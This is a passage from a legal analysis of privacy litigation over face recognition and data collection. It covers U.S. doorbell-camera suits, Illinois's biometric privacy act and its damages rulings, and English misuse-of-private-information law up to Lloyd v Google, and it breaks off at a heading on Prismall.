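Google's Nest cameras and Amazon's Ring doorbells can tell a homeowner who is at the door. Once the owner has labelled a face, later alerts include that person's name. The owner chooses to switch the feature on, but the software has to scan everyone who approaches, including the postman and the neighbour's children, to check whether a face is familiar. Few people want to sue their friends, who are often exempt as private users anyway, so plaintiffs have sued the companies.

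People sued Google in federal court in California at least four times in the summer of 2026. In one of the earliest cases, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*, Virginia residents sued on behalf of passers-by whose "faceprints" Google allegedly stores. Another group of Virginians filed eight claims on 9 July, including intrusion upon seclusion and breach of California's right of publicity, the statutory version of the appropriation tort. Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) notes that Google's software also uses signals such as body size and clothing colour when a face is hidden. Those signals could fall outside biometric statutes, which typically protect a list of identifiers such as fingerprints and face geometry, but a judge can apply a tort to any kind of prying. One of the later complaints alleges an intrusion that "goes beyond scanning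 faces", according to Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data*.

*Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that on 4 September Judge Edward Davila combined three of the suits, but not the 9 July one, into *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and gave the plaintiffs until 19 October to file a single complaint. One of the three plaintiffs, a Californian, says that she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes with Nest cameras and could not tell which devices scanned her. This describes well what is wrong with the feature, but it is also a problem for her standing, because she has to show that at least one device scanned her.

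Ring launched its version, Familiar Faces, in December 2025. In June 2026, Charles Sigwalt, a Virginian who had visited friends and relatives who had Ring cameras, sued Amazon and Ring in Washington State for at least $5 million on behalf of everyone in the country whose face the feature had processed. His lawyers at Hagens Berman now list the case as *Ortega v. Amazon.com*. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, Ring says that the feature is off by default, and that it deletes unnamed profiles after 30 days without a match and all face data after 180 days without one. *Ring Lawsuit Claims ‘Familiar Faces’ Feature Violates ‘Basic Notions’ of Consumer Privacy* reports that the plaintiffs dispute these limits, arguing that an owner can cancel the subscription, come back later and find the saved profiles still working.

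Sigwalt had no biometric statute to sue under, so the lawyers relied on general law. They pleaded intrusion upon seclusion, negligence, unjust enrichment, and violations of Virginia's consumer protection act, its computer crimes act and its appropriation statute. They also argue that secretly collecting face data is unfair and deceptive under the Federal Trade Commission Act. Only the Commission can enforce that act, so the plaintiffs mainly use it as a standard that they say Amazon failed to meet.

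Amazon asked the court in September to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broad state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise (Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). Laws in Virginia and Washington give the second argument considerable support. Virginia's data protection act of 2021 requires consent for processing biometric data, but it excludes data generated from photographs or video from its definition and rules out private suits. Washington's biometric act of 2017 has a similar definition, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Both legislatures therefore considered biometric data and decided against letting people sue over a faceprint taken from a doorbell video.

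The plaintiffs' case rests on consent: a doorbell owner cannot agree on behalf of the people who walk past. They also point out that Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which have stricter biometric laws, and say that the company "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws" elsewhere too. This shows that Amazon could afford to protect people. But Amazon can use the same fact to show that where lawmakers wanted a rule they wrote one, and it obeyed. (In Illinois itself, a judge let people who own no Ring doorbell sue the company under BIPA over an earlier alleged collection of faces, as IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported.)

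A better reply for the plaintiffs is that common-law claims do not need a legislature's authorisation. No legislature had approved Pavesich's claim against the insurer, and a statute does not normally abolish a tort unless the legislature makes that clear. This argument works for the intrusion claim but much less well for claims under the Virginia statutes, where a judge has to decide what the legislators meant.

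The intrusion tort is also less useful to Sigwalt in Virginia than almost anywhere else. Virginia enacted a New York-style statute on appropriation, and in *WJLA-TV v. Levin* (2002) its Supreme Court inferred that the legislature had chosen to leave out Prosser's other three torts. That reasoning is very close to Amazon's argument. Sigwalt's lawyers would therefore do better under the law of Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters and courts accept the intrusion tort. But Washington's Supreme Court held in *Mark v. Seattle Times* (1981) that a cameraman who filmed a pharmacist through his shop window had not intruded, since any passer-by could have seen the same thing. If the judge applies the law of each person's home state, a single nationwide class will be very hard to keep together.

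No judge had ruled on Amazon's motion by early October 2026. Standing may be the easier issue for the plaintiffs if they can show that a camera scanned them, because both the Nest and Ring cases are in the Ninth Circuit, where *Patel* is still a useful precedent. Amazon and Google can respond that the *Patel* judges relied partly on the Illinois legislature's decision to protect faceprints, and that neither Virginia nor Washington has made a similar decision for doorbell video.

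### A verdict under a law from 1967

In August 2025, a jury in California found against Meta under older law in *Frasco v. Flo Health*. The plaintiffs had used Flo, an app in which women record their periods and pregnancies. Between 2016 and 2019, the app contained software from Google and Facebook, now Meta, that sent the two companies reports of what users did in it. Google settled, and Flo settled during the trial, for a combined $56 million, which left Meta as the only defendant.

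The successful claim came from the California Invasion of Privacy Act, not from one of Prosser's torts. The act, passed in 1967 with telephone taps and hidden microphones in mind, forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone involved. The jury found that Meta had intentionally done this, that the users reasonably expected nobody to be listening in, and that they had not consented. Meta disagreed with the verdict, and had argued that it prohibits app developers from sending it sensitive health information. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the recording was highly offensive, and the act sets statutory damages of $5,000 per violation. Because of the settlement, the invasion of privacy claims against Flo never reached the jury.

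Plaintiffs can also win on the intrusion tort. A month later, another San Francisco jury found in *Rodriguez v. Google* that the company had intruded on the seclusion of about 98 million people by collecting data about their app use after they had turned off a tracking setting. It awarded about $425 million, or a little over $4 each. The tort has no fixed damages, so the jury decided what the intrusion was worth.

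Claimants have begun to use the 1967 act against AI. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon complained that Google's call-centre AI software had listened to their calls. Google argued that it was merely a tool of the company they had called, like a tape recorder. The judge let the case proceed under the act's wiretapping provision because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own models, which would make it an outsider to the conversation. The people suing over doorbells cannot easily use this argument, because someone who walks past a camera in silence has not communicated anything.

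## The Illinois biometric privacy law: what happens when individuals can sue for fixed sums

The people suing over doorbell cameras need a judge to apply an old tort to a new kind of scan. In Illinois they would have the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which explicitly covers scans of face geometry and lets the person scanned sue for a fixed sum without proving that the scan was offensive or harmed her. Illinois is therefore the best place in the United States to see what private lawsuits do when a legislature makes them easy and valuable.

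The legislators who passed the Illinois *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) were mostly worried about payments. In its opening findings, they noted that large companies had picked Chicago and other places in the state to test finger-scan payments at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. They reasoned that people can replace a leaked social security number but not a fingerprint. Pay By Touch, which ran such a system in supermarkets, had gone bankrupt a few months earlier, and its customers did not know who might buy their prints.

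### Duties and fixed sums

The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, scans of hand or face geometry, and any information based on these that identifies a person. It does not cover photographs. Facebook and other companies argued that it therefore does not cover face templates computed from photographs, but judges have generally disagreed.

Before a company collects this data, it must tell the person in writing that it will do so, why, and for how long, and get her written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data, and destroy it once the purpose is met or within three years of her last contact, whichever comes first. It may share the data only with her consent, to complete a payment she asked for, or when the law or a warrant requires it. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it, even with her consent.

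These duties are light for an employer with a fingerprint time clock. The act lets employers make signing the release a condition of the job, so a one-page form and a published policy meet most of the requirements. For a company whose doorbell cameras scan strangers, the consent rule is close to a ban, because it covers "a person's or a customer's" data and passers-by do not stop to sign a form.

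"Any person aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, or for their actual loss if that is greater. They can also ask for an injunction and their lawyers' fees, which Americans normally pay themselves even when they win.

### The act's own exemptions

Unlike the Australian and European laws, BIPA has no personal-use exemption. Its definition of a "private entity" starts with "any individual", so as worded, a man in Chicago who ran a stranger's face through recognition software would owe her the same sum as a company would, though he may not have the money to pay it.

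The act exempts state and local agencies, the courts, and their contractors "when working for" them. Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues found in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2025) that only 1% of BIPA suits in federal court involved iris scans, which they think is probably because governments are the main users of iris scanners. In April 2026 an Illinois appeals court narrowed the exemption for contractors in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services*, a case that, according to Legal Newsline, arose from fingerprint time clocks. The court held that a government contract does not give a company immunity for everything it does, as Crowell & Moring's *Government Contractors, Take Note* explains.

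The act partly exempts hospitals. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), nurses had to scan their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets. The Illinois Supreme Court held that they could not sue over the scans, because the act excludes information a hospital collects for treatment, payment or operations under the federal health privacy law.

Banks are exempt because a federal statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, already regulates how financial institutions handle customers' information. But that statute does not let individuals sue, so a bank's customers must rely on regulators to enforce it. Courts have also applied the exemption to universities. A federal judge dismissed a student's claim that Northwestern University had collected biometric data without proper consent, because the university lends money to students on a significant scale. Another judge dismissed a suit over the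 monitoring of online exams because the university took part in the federal student aid programme, according to Orrick's *District Court says university is a financial institution* (2022).

Lopez and Hasan (2026), in *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act*, describe how the exemption has since come to cover financial institutions' suppliers. Customers who phoned the insurer John Hancock about their retirement accounts alleged that a security company, Pindrop, had identified them by their voices without asking. In May 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that Pindrop was exempt, relying on a Federal Reserve rule that classifies identity checks as closely related to banking. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, was considering a similar case in June. Judges sometimes reject the exemption.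 In 2020 one declined, at an early stage of the case, to accept that a company describing itself as a leader in entertainment software was a financial institution.

Meta wants the exemption to cover far more. Plaintiffs in Illinois accuse it of harvesting the faces of Facebook and Instagram users to train AI models. In November 2026 Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their own photos and partly because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. (A suit that Kimery (2026), in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, describes accuses the company of extracting face data from the same two services for its glasses.)

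The argument has some basis in the text, though it sounds far-fetched. The act exempts "a financial institution or an affiliate of a financial institution that is subject to" the federal statute. If "that is subject to" describes the financial institution, then a regulated payments subsidiary could exempt its whole corporate family, including the social networks. If it describes the affiliate, Meta would have to show that the federal statute regulates Meta itself. The first reading would make the law very odd. Apple, Google and Amazon also have payments businesses, so the companies with the most face data could be exempt while a restaurant with a biometric time clock would still be covered. A judge who considers the exemption's purpose should have little trouble rejecting that reading, since the federal rules on bank customers' records don't protect people who appear in photos on social networks.

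A private right of action covers only what its statute covers, so the student with a claim against her university cannot sue under BIPA. She can still sue for intrusion, a tort Illinois recognises, because the exemption is limited to what is "in this Act". But she would have to show that the intrusion was highly offensive and prove what her distress is worth. More people may end up in her position, since legislators keep proposing new exemptions. The ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*, a campaign page, lists one bill that would exempt "security purposes" from the consent rule and another that would exempt employers with five or fewer workers from the law.

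### From two suits a year to hundreds

Plaintiffs filed only about two suits a year under the act, on average, from 2008 to 2016, according to Maatman and Riley (2026) in *DMCAR Trend #4*. Both work at Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies in these cases. The first prominent cases came in 2015, when plaintiffs filed four class actions against Facebook over its photo-tagging feature and one against the photo-printing service Shutterfly.

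Much of the problem was the word "aggrieved", which the act does not define. Six Flags scanned the thumb of Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son for a season pass to its amusement park. She sued, and the company argued that he was not aggrieved because he had not been harmed. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that a violation of the act was enough to make him aggrieved. It reasoned that liability without proof of harm, besides compensating people, gives companies the "strongest possible incentive to conform to the law".

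Four sources counted the suits around the time of this ruling and later ones: Fensom and colleagues, of the consultancy Analysis Group; Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, a study for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress; Bloomberg Law, as reported in Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down* (2024); and Maatman and Riley.

| Count | What it covers | Suits filed |
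|---|---|---|
| Fensom and colleagues | Federal courts only | 12 in 2018; 173 in 2020 |
| Harger | State and federal courts | 9 in 2018; 134 in 2019; 209 in 2020 |
| Bloomberg Law, in Biometric Update | Federal courts only | Nearly 90 in 2020; about 80 in 2023; 13 in the first quarter of 2024 |
| Maatman and Riley | Suits invoking BIPA, apparently class actions in state and federal courts | 362 in 2022; 417 in 2023; 427 in 2024; 150 in 2025 |

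The counts of lawsuits are inconsistent. For 2018, Fensom and colleagues found more suits in the federal courts alone than Harger found in all courts, and for 2020 they found almost twice as many as Bloomberg Law did. Different databases and search methods probably explain much of the difference, so following one count over time is safer than comparing two.

Each count of lawsuits that spans *Rosenbach* shows a more than tenfold increase within two years. Legislators had not amended the act in that time, and employers had been using fingerprint clocks for years, so the ruling is the most plausible cause. Many of the companies had presumably been breaking the law all along, and after the ruling lawyers saw that it was worthwhile to look for violations.

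### The price of a scan

*Rosenbach* decided who could sue but not how to count violations. In *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, the first BIPA case to reach a verdict, truck drivers had to scan their fingerprints to enter the company's rail yards. In October 2022 a jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver. At $5,000 each, the award was $228 million.

But each driver had passed through the gates many times. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises with every scan. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned a finger to see their pay stubs and use the computers. The company estimated that if she sued on behalf of all 9,500 current and former workers, it could owe more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker. The majority thought the act's wording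 required it to count claims this way, and asked the legislature to look at the damages. It also noted that a winner "may" recover the fixed sums, so a judge could award less, and that nothing in the act authorised an award that would destroy a business. Justice Overstreet dissented, arguing that legislators had wanted companies to use biometrics safely and had not meant to impose "crippling liability".

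White Castle was never likely to pay $17 billion, and it settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, a little under $1,000 per worker. After *Cothron*, the trial judge in the BNSF case threw out the $228 million award because the damages were discretionary, and the railway settled for $75 million before a new jury could set a figure. Even so, a defendant facing a theoretical bill of billions will pay a lot to settle rather than let a judge decide the amount.

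The Illinois General Assembly responded in August 2024 with *Public Act 103-0769*. Under the act, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and that person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". A parallel rule covers repeated disclosure to the same recipient. A worker whose employer collected her fingerprint and also passed it to a supplier may still argue for one recovery of each kind. Kilpatrick's *Illinois legislature passes bill amending BIPA violation accrual standards* estimates that White Castle's exposure under the new rule would have been closer to $10 million to $50 million, which is about 9,500 workers at $1,000 or $5,000 each.

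The amendment did not say whether it applied to suits already in progress. The answer mattered a great deal in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, in which Reginald Clay alleged that the railway had made him scan his fingerprint about 1,500 times to enter its facilities.

- If every scan counts, 1,500 scans at $5,000 come to $7.5 million, or $1.5 million at the negligent rate of $1,000.
- If the amendment applies, he can recover at most $5,000, or $1,000 if the railway was only negligent.

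His claim therefore shrinks by a factor of 1,500. In one of the two cases the court heard with his, the proposed class had more than 2,800 members and the possible total was billions of dollars, according to Mondaq's *A Significant Win for Illinois Businesses*.

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that the amendment applies to pending suits. Under Illinois law, courts presume that a change to people's rights and duties applies only to the future, while a change to procedure or remedies also governs cases already in court. The judges reasoned that the legislature had changed only the remedy, because it had rewritten the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties alone. Most of the trial judges who had considered the question had reached the opposite conclusion. One of them, Elaine Bucklo, had first ruled for the companies and then reversed herself four months later.

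The plaintiffs had a decent argument that the amendment was more than procedural, since *Cothron* gave each scan its own claim and the new rule looks like it turns 1,500 claims into one. According to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, the court replied that *Cothron* had decided when a claim arises, not how much a winner receives. The court also reasoned that nobody has a settled right to damages that a judge may refuse to award. That second point relies on remarks in *Cothron* that were not part of the decision, according to JD Supra's *BIPA Bellwether*, which adds that the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree. A federal court can only predict state law, and Illinois appeals courts had not ruled on the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared.

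*Clay* may also hurt companies by making it harder to reach the $5 million threshold for moving a class action to federal court, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question*. With one recovery per person, a class needs more than 1,000 people at $5,000 each, or more than 5,000 at $1,000 each. Smaller classes will tend to stay in the Illinois courts, where *Rosenbach* applies and plaintiffs don't have to show the concrete injury that federal courts require.

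Filings fell 65%, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, even though the fixed sums and the duties stayed the same. Maatman and Riley think lawyers moved to statutes that pay better, especially the California wiretapping act of 1967, which allows $5,000 per violation. This is an inference, but it fits the timing. Lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) thought other factors also contributed. Some of the fall may be because more employers now collect signatures, which would be a success for the act. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

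### Who sued, and who got the money

Most of these cases are about biometric timekeeping at work, which accounted for 88% of the suits in Harger's study. The study's publisher, the Chamber of Progress, represents technology companies and used it to argue against copying BIPA in other states, so the figure needs checking against another source. Fensom and colleagues found that workers brought 58% of the federal cases between 2015 and September 2024, and consumers 42%. The two results are compatible because disputes between Illinois employers and their Illinois staff usually stay in state court, which Harger's count includes and Fensom's does not. Harger also calculated the 88% before removing duplicates, such as cases that had moved between courts.

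The typical defendant is an employer or the company that supplied its time clock, not an AI developer. Of the federal cases brought by workers, 83% were about fingerprints. Consumers' cases are much closer to the subject of AI regulation, since 84% concerned face geometry, often in tools for verifying identity or trying on glasses and make-up through a phone camera. Lawsuits follow new products quickly. Federal cases over software that watches students during online exams rose from one in 2020 to eight in 2021, after universities adopted it in the pandemic. The 2008 statute covered this software without amendment because legislators had defined the data it protects without specifying the technology.

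Suppliers can be liable as well. Kronos, which makes time clocks, paid $15.3 million to workers at companies that used its clocks. Fensom and colleagues report that courts have been less willing to hold a firm liable if it only provided a component or cloud storage.

Harger reports that in eight settlements of consumer cases, law firms received an average of $11.5 million per firm per case, while individuals received $506. The numbers may well be right, but they compare a firm's pay for years of risky work with the payment to one person who filled in a form. The lawyers' share of the fund matters more. In the $650 million Facebook settlement, the judge gave the lawyers $97.5 million, or 15%. Shares of a third or more are common in smaller cases, and they are a better reason for complaint.

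The amount people receive for the same kind of breach also varies widely from case to case. The last column below shows each settlement divided by the number of people it covered, before fees.

| Settlement | Total | People covered | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, drivers' fingerprints | $75 million | 45,600 | about $1,640 |
| White Castle, workers' fingerprints | about $9.4 million | about 9,500 | about $990 |
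| Facebook, face templates | $650 million | about 6.9 million | about $94 |
| A school software company, face and voice models | $8.75 million | about 660,000 | about $13 |

The last of these is from 2025, as National Law Review reported. The act sets a fixed sum of $1,000 for a negligent violation, and only the railway, which had already lost a jury trial, paid clearly more than that per person. Companies with millions of users pay much less per person because both sides know that a judge would be unlikely to award everyone the full sum. Few people claim, which raises the payments to those who do. Roughly one in five members of the Facebook class applied, and they received about $397 each. That is still far more than the roughly €100 that German courts have suggested for lost control over data.

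Some claimants get nothing because the data collected about them could not identify them. Facebook's system also processed the faces of people without accounts who appeared in other people's photos, and one of them, Clayton Zellmer, sued. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that data must at least be capable of identifying a person to fall under the act, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2024*. Zellmer lost because the strings of numbers Facebook computed for non-users could not identify them. Benesch, another law firm, notes that the court distinguished this from data that could identify someone but that the company never used to do so. A doorbell that keeps a stranger's faceprint in case she comes back is much closer to the latter.

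### What companies changed

The clearest changes are in products that companies offer in most places but not in Illinois. Ring does not offer Familiar Faces there, and Google does not offer the equivalent Nest feature. Sony never sold its robot dog Aibo, which learns to recognise its owners' faces, to people in Illinois. When Meta began testing face recognition against scam advertisements in 2024, it excluded Illinois and Texas along with the EU and the UK.

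Companies rarely say why they withdraw features, but Meta did in May 2022, when it switched off some face filters and avatars on Instagram and Facebook in Illinois and Texas. It said that the filters were not face recognition and that it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits under the two states' laws. It later restored them for users who gave permission. This is unusually direct evidence that the laws affected a company's conduct, because Meta named them as the cause. But if Meta was right about its filters, people in Illinois temporarily lost a harmless feature because of a statute that did not cover it.

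Texas complicates the case for private suits. Only the attorney general can sue under its biometric law, yet companies avoid Texas almost as carefully as Illinois. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same photo-tagging feature, more than twice what it had paid the Illinois class. A determined public enforcer with large penalties can evidently frighten companies at least as much as class actions can. But Texas passed its law in 2001, amended it in 2009, and didn't bring its first case, the one against Meta, until February 2022, a year after a judge had approved the Illinois settlement. The attorney general probably learned from the private suit what such a claim was worth.

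In its settlement, Facebook agreed to turn face recognition off by default for users who had not opted in, and to delete the face templates of class members who did not consent. In November 2021 it closed its photo-tagging system worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, citing public concern and the lack of clear rules. Many people credit BIPA with the closure because the Illinois case had cost Facebook $650 million earlier that year. They may be right, but Facebook was also under a 2019 Federal Trade Commission order that restricted its use of face recognition. The settlement explains the promised deletions in Illinois, but how much it contributed to the worldwide closure is unknown.

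Two cases against Clearview AI under the same act ended very differently. The ACLU sued in an Illinois state court on behalf of groups that work with survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and others who could be in danger if found. It sought a court order rather than damages. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its use of public photographs, but the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. In the settlement of May 2022, Clearview agreed never again to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its face database. It also agreed not to sell access to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. BIPA exempts the police, so no one could have obtained that order against them directly, but the claimants could sue their supplier.

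The $50 million settlement came from the separate class action for damages. Clearview could not afford to pay, so the class received a 23% stake in the company, which the parties valued at a little over $50 million. The class gets cash if Clearview goes public or is sold, or can choose a share of revenue instead, so its members profit if Clearview does well. More than twenty attorneys general objected, partly because the agreement did not limit what Clearview does, but a federal judge approved it in March 2025.

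Other companies carry on and fight the lawsuits. Apple's Photos app, which iPhone owners cannot remove, sorts pictures by the people in them. Users sued in 2020. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that both sides agree that Apple never published a policy for destroying the faceprints, and never notified any user in Illinois or obtained their written consent. Apple argues that it has no biometric data, because the faceprints belong to the phone's owner and Apple encrypts the copies on its servers so that it cannot read them.

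On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected most of that defence. In her view, a company that can lock, move or delete data controls it, even if the company cannot read it. She removed one group of users, whose claim rested only on cropped pictures of faces, and refused to find Apple liable without a trial. It is still undecided whether the faceprints count as scans of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the ones that never leave the device. If Apple does not control those, a company could scan faces in Illinois without asking anybody, as long as the scanning and storage stay on the customer's own hardware.

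## The United Kingdom: misuse of private information and the end of mass claims

England has no equivalent of BIPA. Its data protection law, the UK GDPR, is the version of the EU regulation that the country kept after Brexit. It lets people claim compensation for a breach, but it sets no fixed sum and leaves out individuals acting for household purposes. Where it doesn't help, a person whose face or medical record has gone astray relies mainly on misuse of private information, a tort that English judges developed in the early 2000s after refusing to create a wider one. (England and Wales share one legal system, usually called English law.)

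### From breach of confidence to a privacy tort

In 1990 journalists from the *Sunday Sport* walked into the hospital room where the actor Gorden Kaye was recovering from brain surgery, photographed him and claimed to have interviewed him. The Court of Appeal held that he had no right to privacy in English law. The court could only stop the paper from pretending that he had agreed to the interview. The judges asked Parliament to change the law, but it did not.

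The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, faced a similar gap in *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003). Prison officers in Leeds had strip-searched Mary Wainwright and her son Alan, who were visiting another of her sons, and had broken the prison's own rules for such searches. The Wainwrights asked the judges to recognise a general tort of invasion of privacy. Lord Hoffmann refused. He thought privacy was a value behind many existing rules but too general to be a rule itself, and that a general tort would need detailed limits that only Parliament could write. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the search had violated the Wainwrights' right to private life and that English law had given them no effective remedy.

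Seven months after refusing in *Wainwright* to create a general right to sue for invasion of privacy, the Lords allowed claims for misuse of private information. They relied on breach of confidence, which traditionally stopped people from revealing secrets entrusted to them, and on the Human Rights Act, which since October 2000 had required courts to respect the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and Article 10 protects freedom of expression.

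The *Daily Mirror* reported that the model Naomi Campbell, who had publicly denied taking drugs, was attending Narcotics Anonymous, and printed photographs of her outside a meeting. In *Campbell v MGN* (2004), the House of Lords held that the paper could owe her a duty even though she had not confided in it, because a duty arises whenever someone obtains information that they know or ought to know is private. Lord Nicholls suggested calling this wrong "misuse of private information". Campbell accepted that the paper could expose her lie about drugs, but the judges decided by three votes to two that it had gone too far in publishing the details of her treatment and the photographs.

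Judges now apply the tort in two stages. They first ask whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. In *Murray v Express Newspapers* (2008) the Court of Appeal listed the relevant factors, including what the claimant was doing and where, the nature and purpose of the intrusion, whether the claimant consented, and how the intrusion affected them. If the claimant had that expectation, the judge weighs their privacy against competing rights, usually a publisher's freedom of expression. Neither right has automatic priority, so the judge compares how much each side would lose in the particular case.

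Unlike in the United States, the claimant does not have to show that the defendant's conduct was highly offensive. Being in public does not necessarily defeat her claim either. In *Murray*, an agency secretly photographed J.K. Rowling's infant son in a pushchair on a street, and the Court of Appeal thought it at least arguable that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy. On Prosser's reasoning he would have had none, since any passer-by could see him.

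The American shop customer whose purchases reveal that she is pregnant would therefore have a better case in England. A judge would ask whether her pregnancy was private, and would care less that she had handed over the shopping data herself. But English courts have barely considered how the tort applies to inferences that software draws.

Rowling's son sued in London, although he was photographed in Edinburgh. Scotland has its own courts and its own law of civil wrongs, and English rulings on misuse of private information do not bind Scottish judges. The data protection and human rights statutes apply in Scotland too. In a 2019 case about police officers' WhatsApp messages, a judge of the Court of Session held that Scottish common law includes a right to privacy. Scotland has had its own procedure for group claims since 2020, but it covers only people who opt in.

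### What stands in for an intrusion tort

English judges have kept to *Wainwright*, so England still has no intrusion tort. This matters when someone intrudes without learning anything. If a man points a dummy camera at his neighbour's bedroom window, she may feel watched every night, but he obtains no information to misuse. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 may help her if he has done such things at least twice. Three later cases have narrowed the gap.

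*Gulati v MGN* (2015) concerned journalists at the *Mirror* papers who had listened to celebrities' voicemail. The judge awarded eight claimants between £72,500 and £260,250 each. One of them, the BBC executive Alan Yentob, received £85,000 although the papers had never published a story based on his messages. MGN argued that damages should compensate people only for their distress, but the Court of Appeal held that claimants can also recover for losing control over their private information. Listening is therefore enough for a claim, even if the listener tells nobody, so the law covers much of what the American intrusion tort does. But the awards in *Gulati* were for years of hacking, and damages for a single face scan would be far lower.

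*Vidal-Hall v Google* (2015) helped people sue technology companies. Three people alleged that Google had tracked their browsing on Apple's Safari browser, which was set to block such tracking. The Court of Appeal classed misuse of private information as a tort, which allowed them to sue Google in England although it was based in California. It also held that people can claim compensation for distress under data protection law without having lost money. The judges disapplied the part of the 1998 statute that barred such claims because it conflicted with the EU directive the statute implemented. Google settled before serving a defence, so no court ruled on whether the tracking was unlawful.

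*Fearn v Tate Gallery* (2023) comes closest to a remedy for being watched. The Tate Modern museum in London had a public viewing platform opposite some flats with glass walls. Hundreds of thousands of visitors a year could look straight in, and many took photographs. The Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the museum was liable in nuisance, a tort that protects the use of land. The owners did not have to prove that any visitor had learned something private, so a company that kept a drone or a camera trained on someone's home might be liable in the same way. But only people with a legal interest in the property can sue, so the ruling doesn't help a guest in the flat or anyone in the street.

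### *Lloyd v Google* and the £3 billion claim

Few people will sue on their own over browsing data, so Richard Lloyd tried to sue Google for everyone affected by the same Safari tracking, which he estimated at more than four million people in England and Wales. A commercial litigation funder financed the claim. Lloyd sought a uniform sum per person, which his letter of claim put at £750, or about £3 billion in total. In the United States, Google had already agreed to pay a $22.5 million civil penalty and $17 million to settle consumer actions over the tracking, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021).

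Parliament has never created a general class action. Lloyd relied instead on a centuries-old procedural rule that lets one person sue on behalf of others who have the "same interest" in a claim, even if they haven't agreed to the case or don't know about it. Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, read the rule generously. Members of the group can have separate claims, and the representative can recover damages for them if the court can calculate the sum in the same way for everyone, for instance because a company charged them all the same unlawful fee.

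Lloyd therefore needed a loss that was identical for four million people. Distress varies from person to person, so he argued that everyone had lost control of their data and that this alone deserved compensation. The court rejected this argument for two reasons.

- The 1998 act gave compensation to a person who "suffers damage by reason of any contravention". The damage therefore had to be something that the breach caused, such as financial loss or distress, and could not be the breach itself. *Gulati* did not help, because it was about the tort, and the two sets of rules need not offer the same remedies.
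- Even if loss of control counted, each person would still have to prove what Google had done with her data. Some people had been tracked for months. Others might have visited a single website, and nobody would pay damages for that.

In effect, Lloyd was asking the judges for the kind of statutory damages that Illinois legislators had chosen to offer in BIPA but Parliament had not provided for data protection. The judgment still leaves companies open to liability, since Lord Leggatt said that Lloyd could have used the representative rule to establish whether Google had broken the law and left individuals to claim their own losses afterwards. Lloyd hadn't proposed this, "doubtless because the proceedings would not be economic", according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary.

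*Closing the Floodgates on Privacy Class Actions* (Goutzamanis, 2023) reports that several other claims, including ones against TikTok, Facebook and the hotel chain Marriott, had been on hold until the ruling. The usual alternative is a group action that people have to join, but Lord Leggatt explained in the judgment, published by the National Archives, why this does not work for small sums. A solicitor has to check each person's eligibility and advise them, which can easily cost more than a claim for a few hundred pounds is worth. Most people also do not join. After an employee of the Morrisons supermarkets put staff data on the internet, fewer than 10,000 of about 100,000 affected workers joined the claim. When companies fixed the price of replica football shirts, 130 of the more than one million people affected joined.

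Parliament solved this problem for competition law. Since 2015 the Competition Appeal Tribunal has been able to hear a claim on behalf of everyone who does not opt out, and to award damages to the whole group without working out each person's loss. Some data claims have moved there. In 2024 the tribunal let the competition lawyer Liza Lovdahl Gormsen go ahead with a claim of more than £2 billion against Meta for about 45 million Facebook users. She argues that Meta abused its dominance by making people hand over their data. Most companies that scan faces or build AI products are not dominant in any market, so their users cannot use this route.

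### *Prismall*: 1.6 million patients and the weakest claim among them

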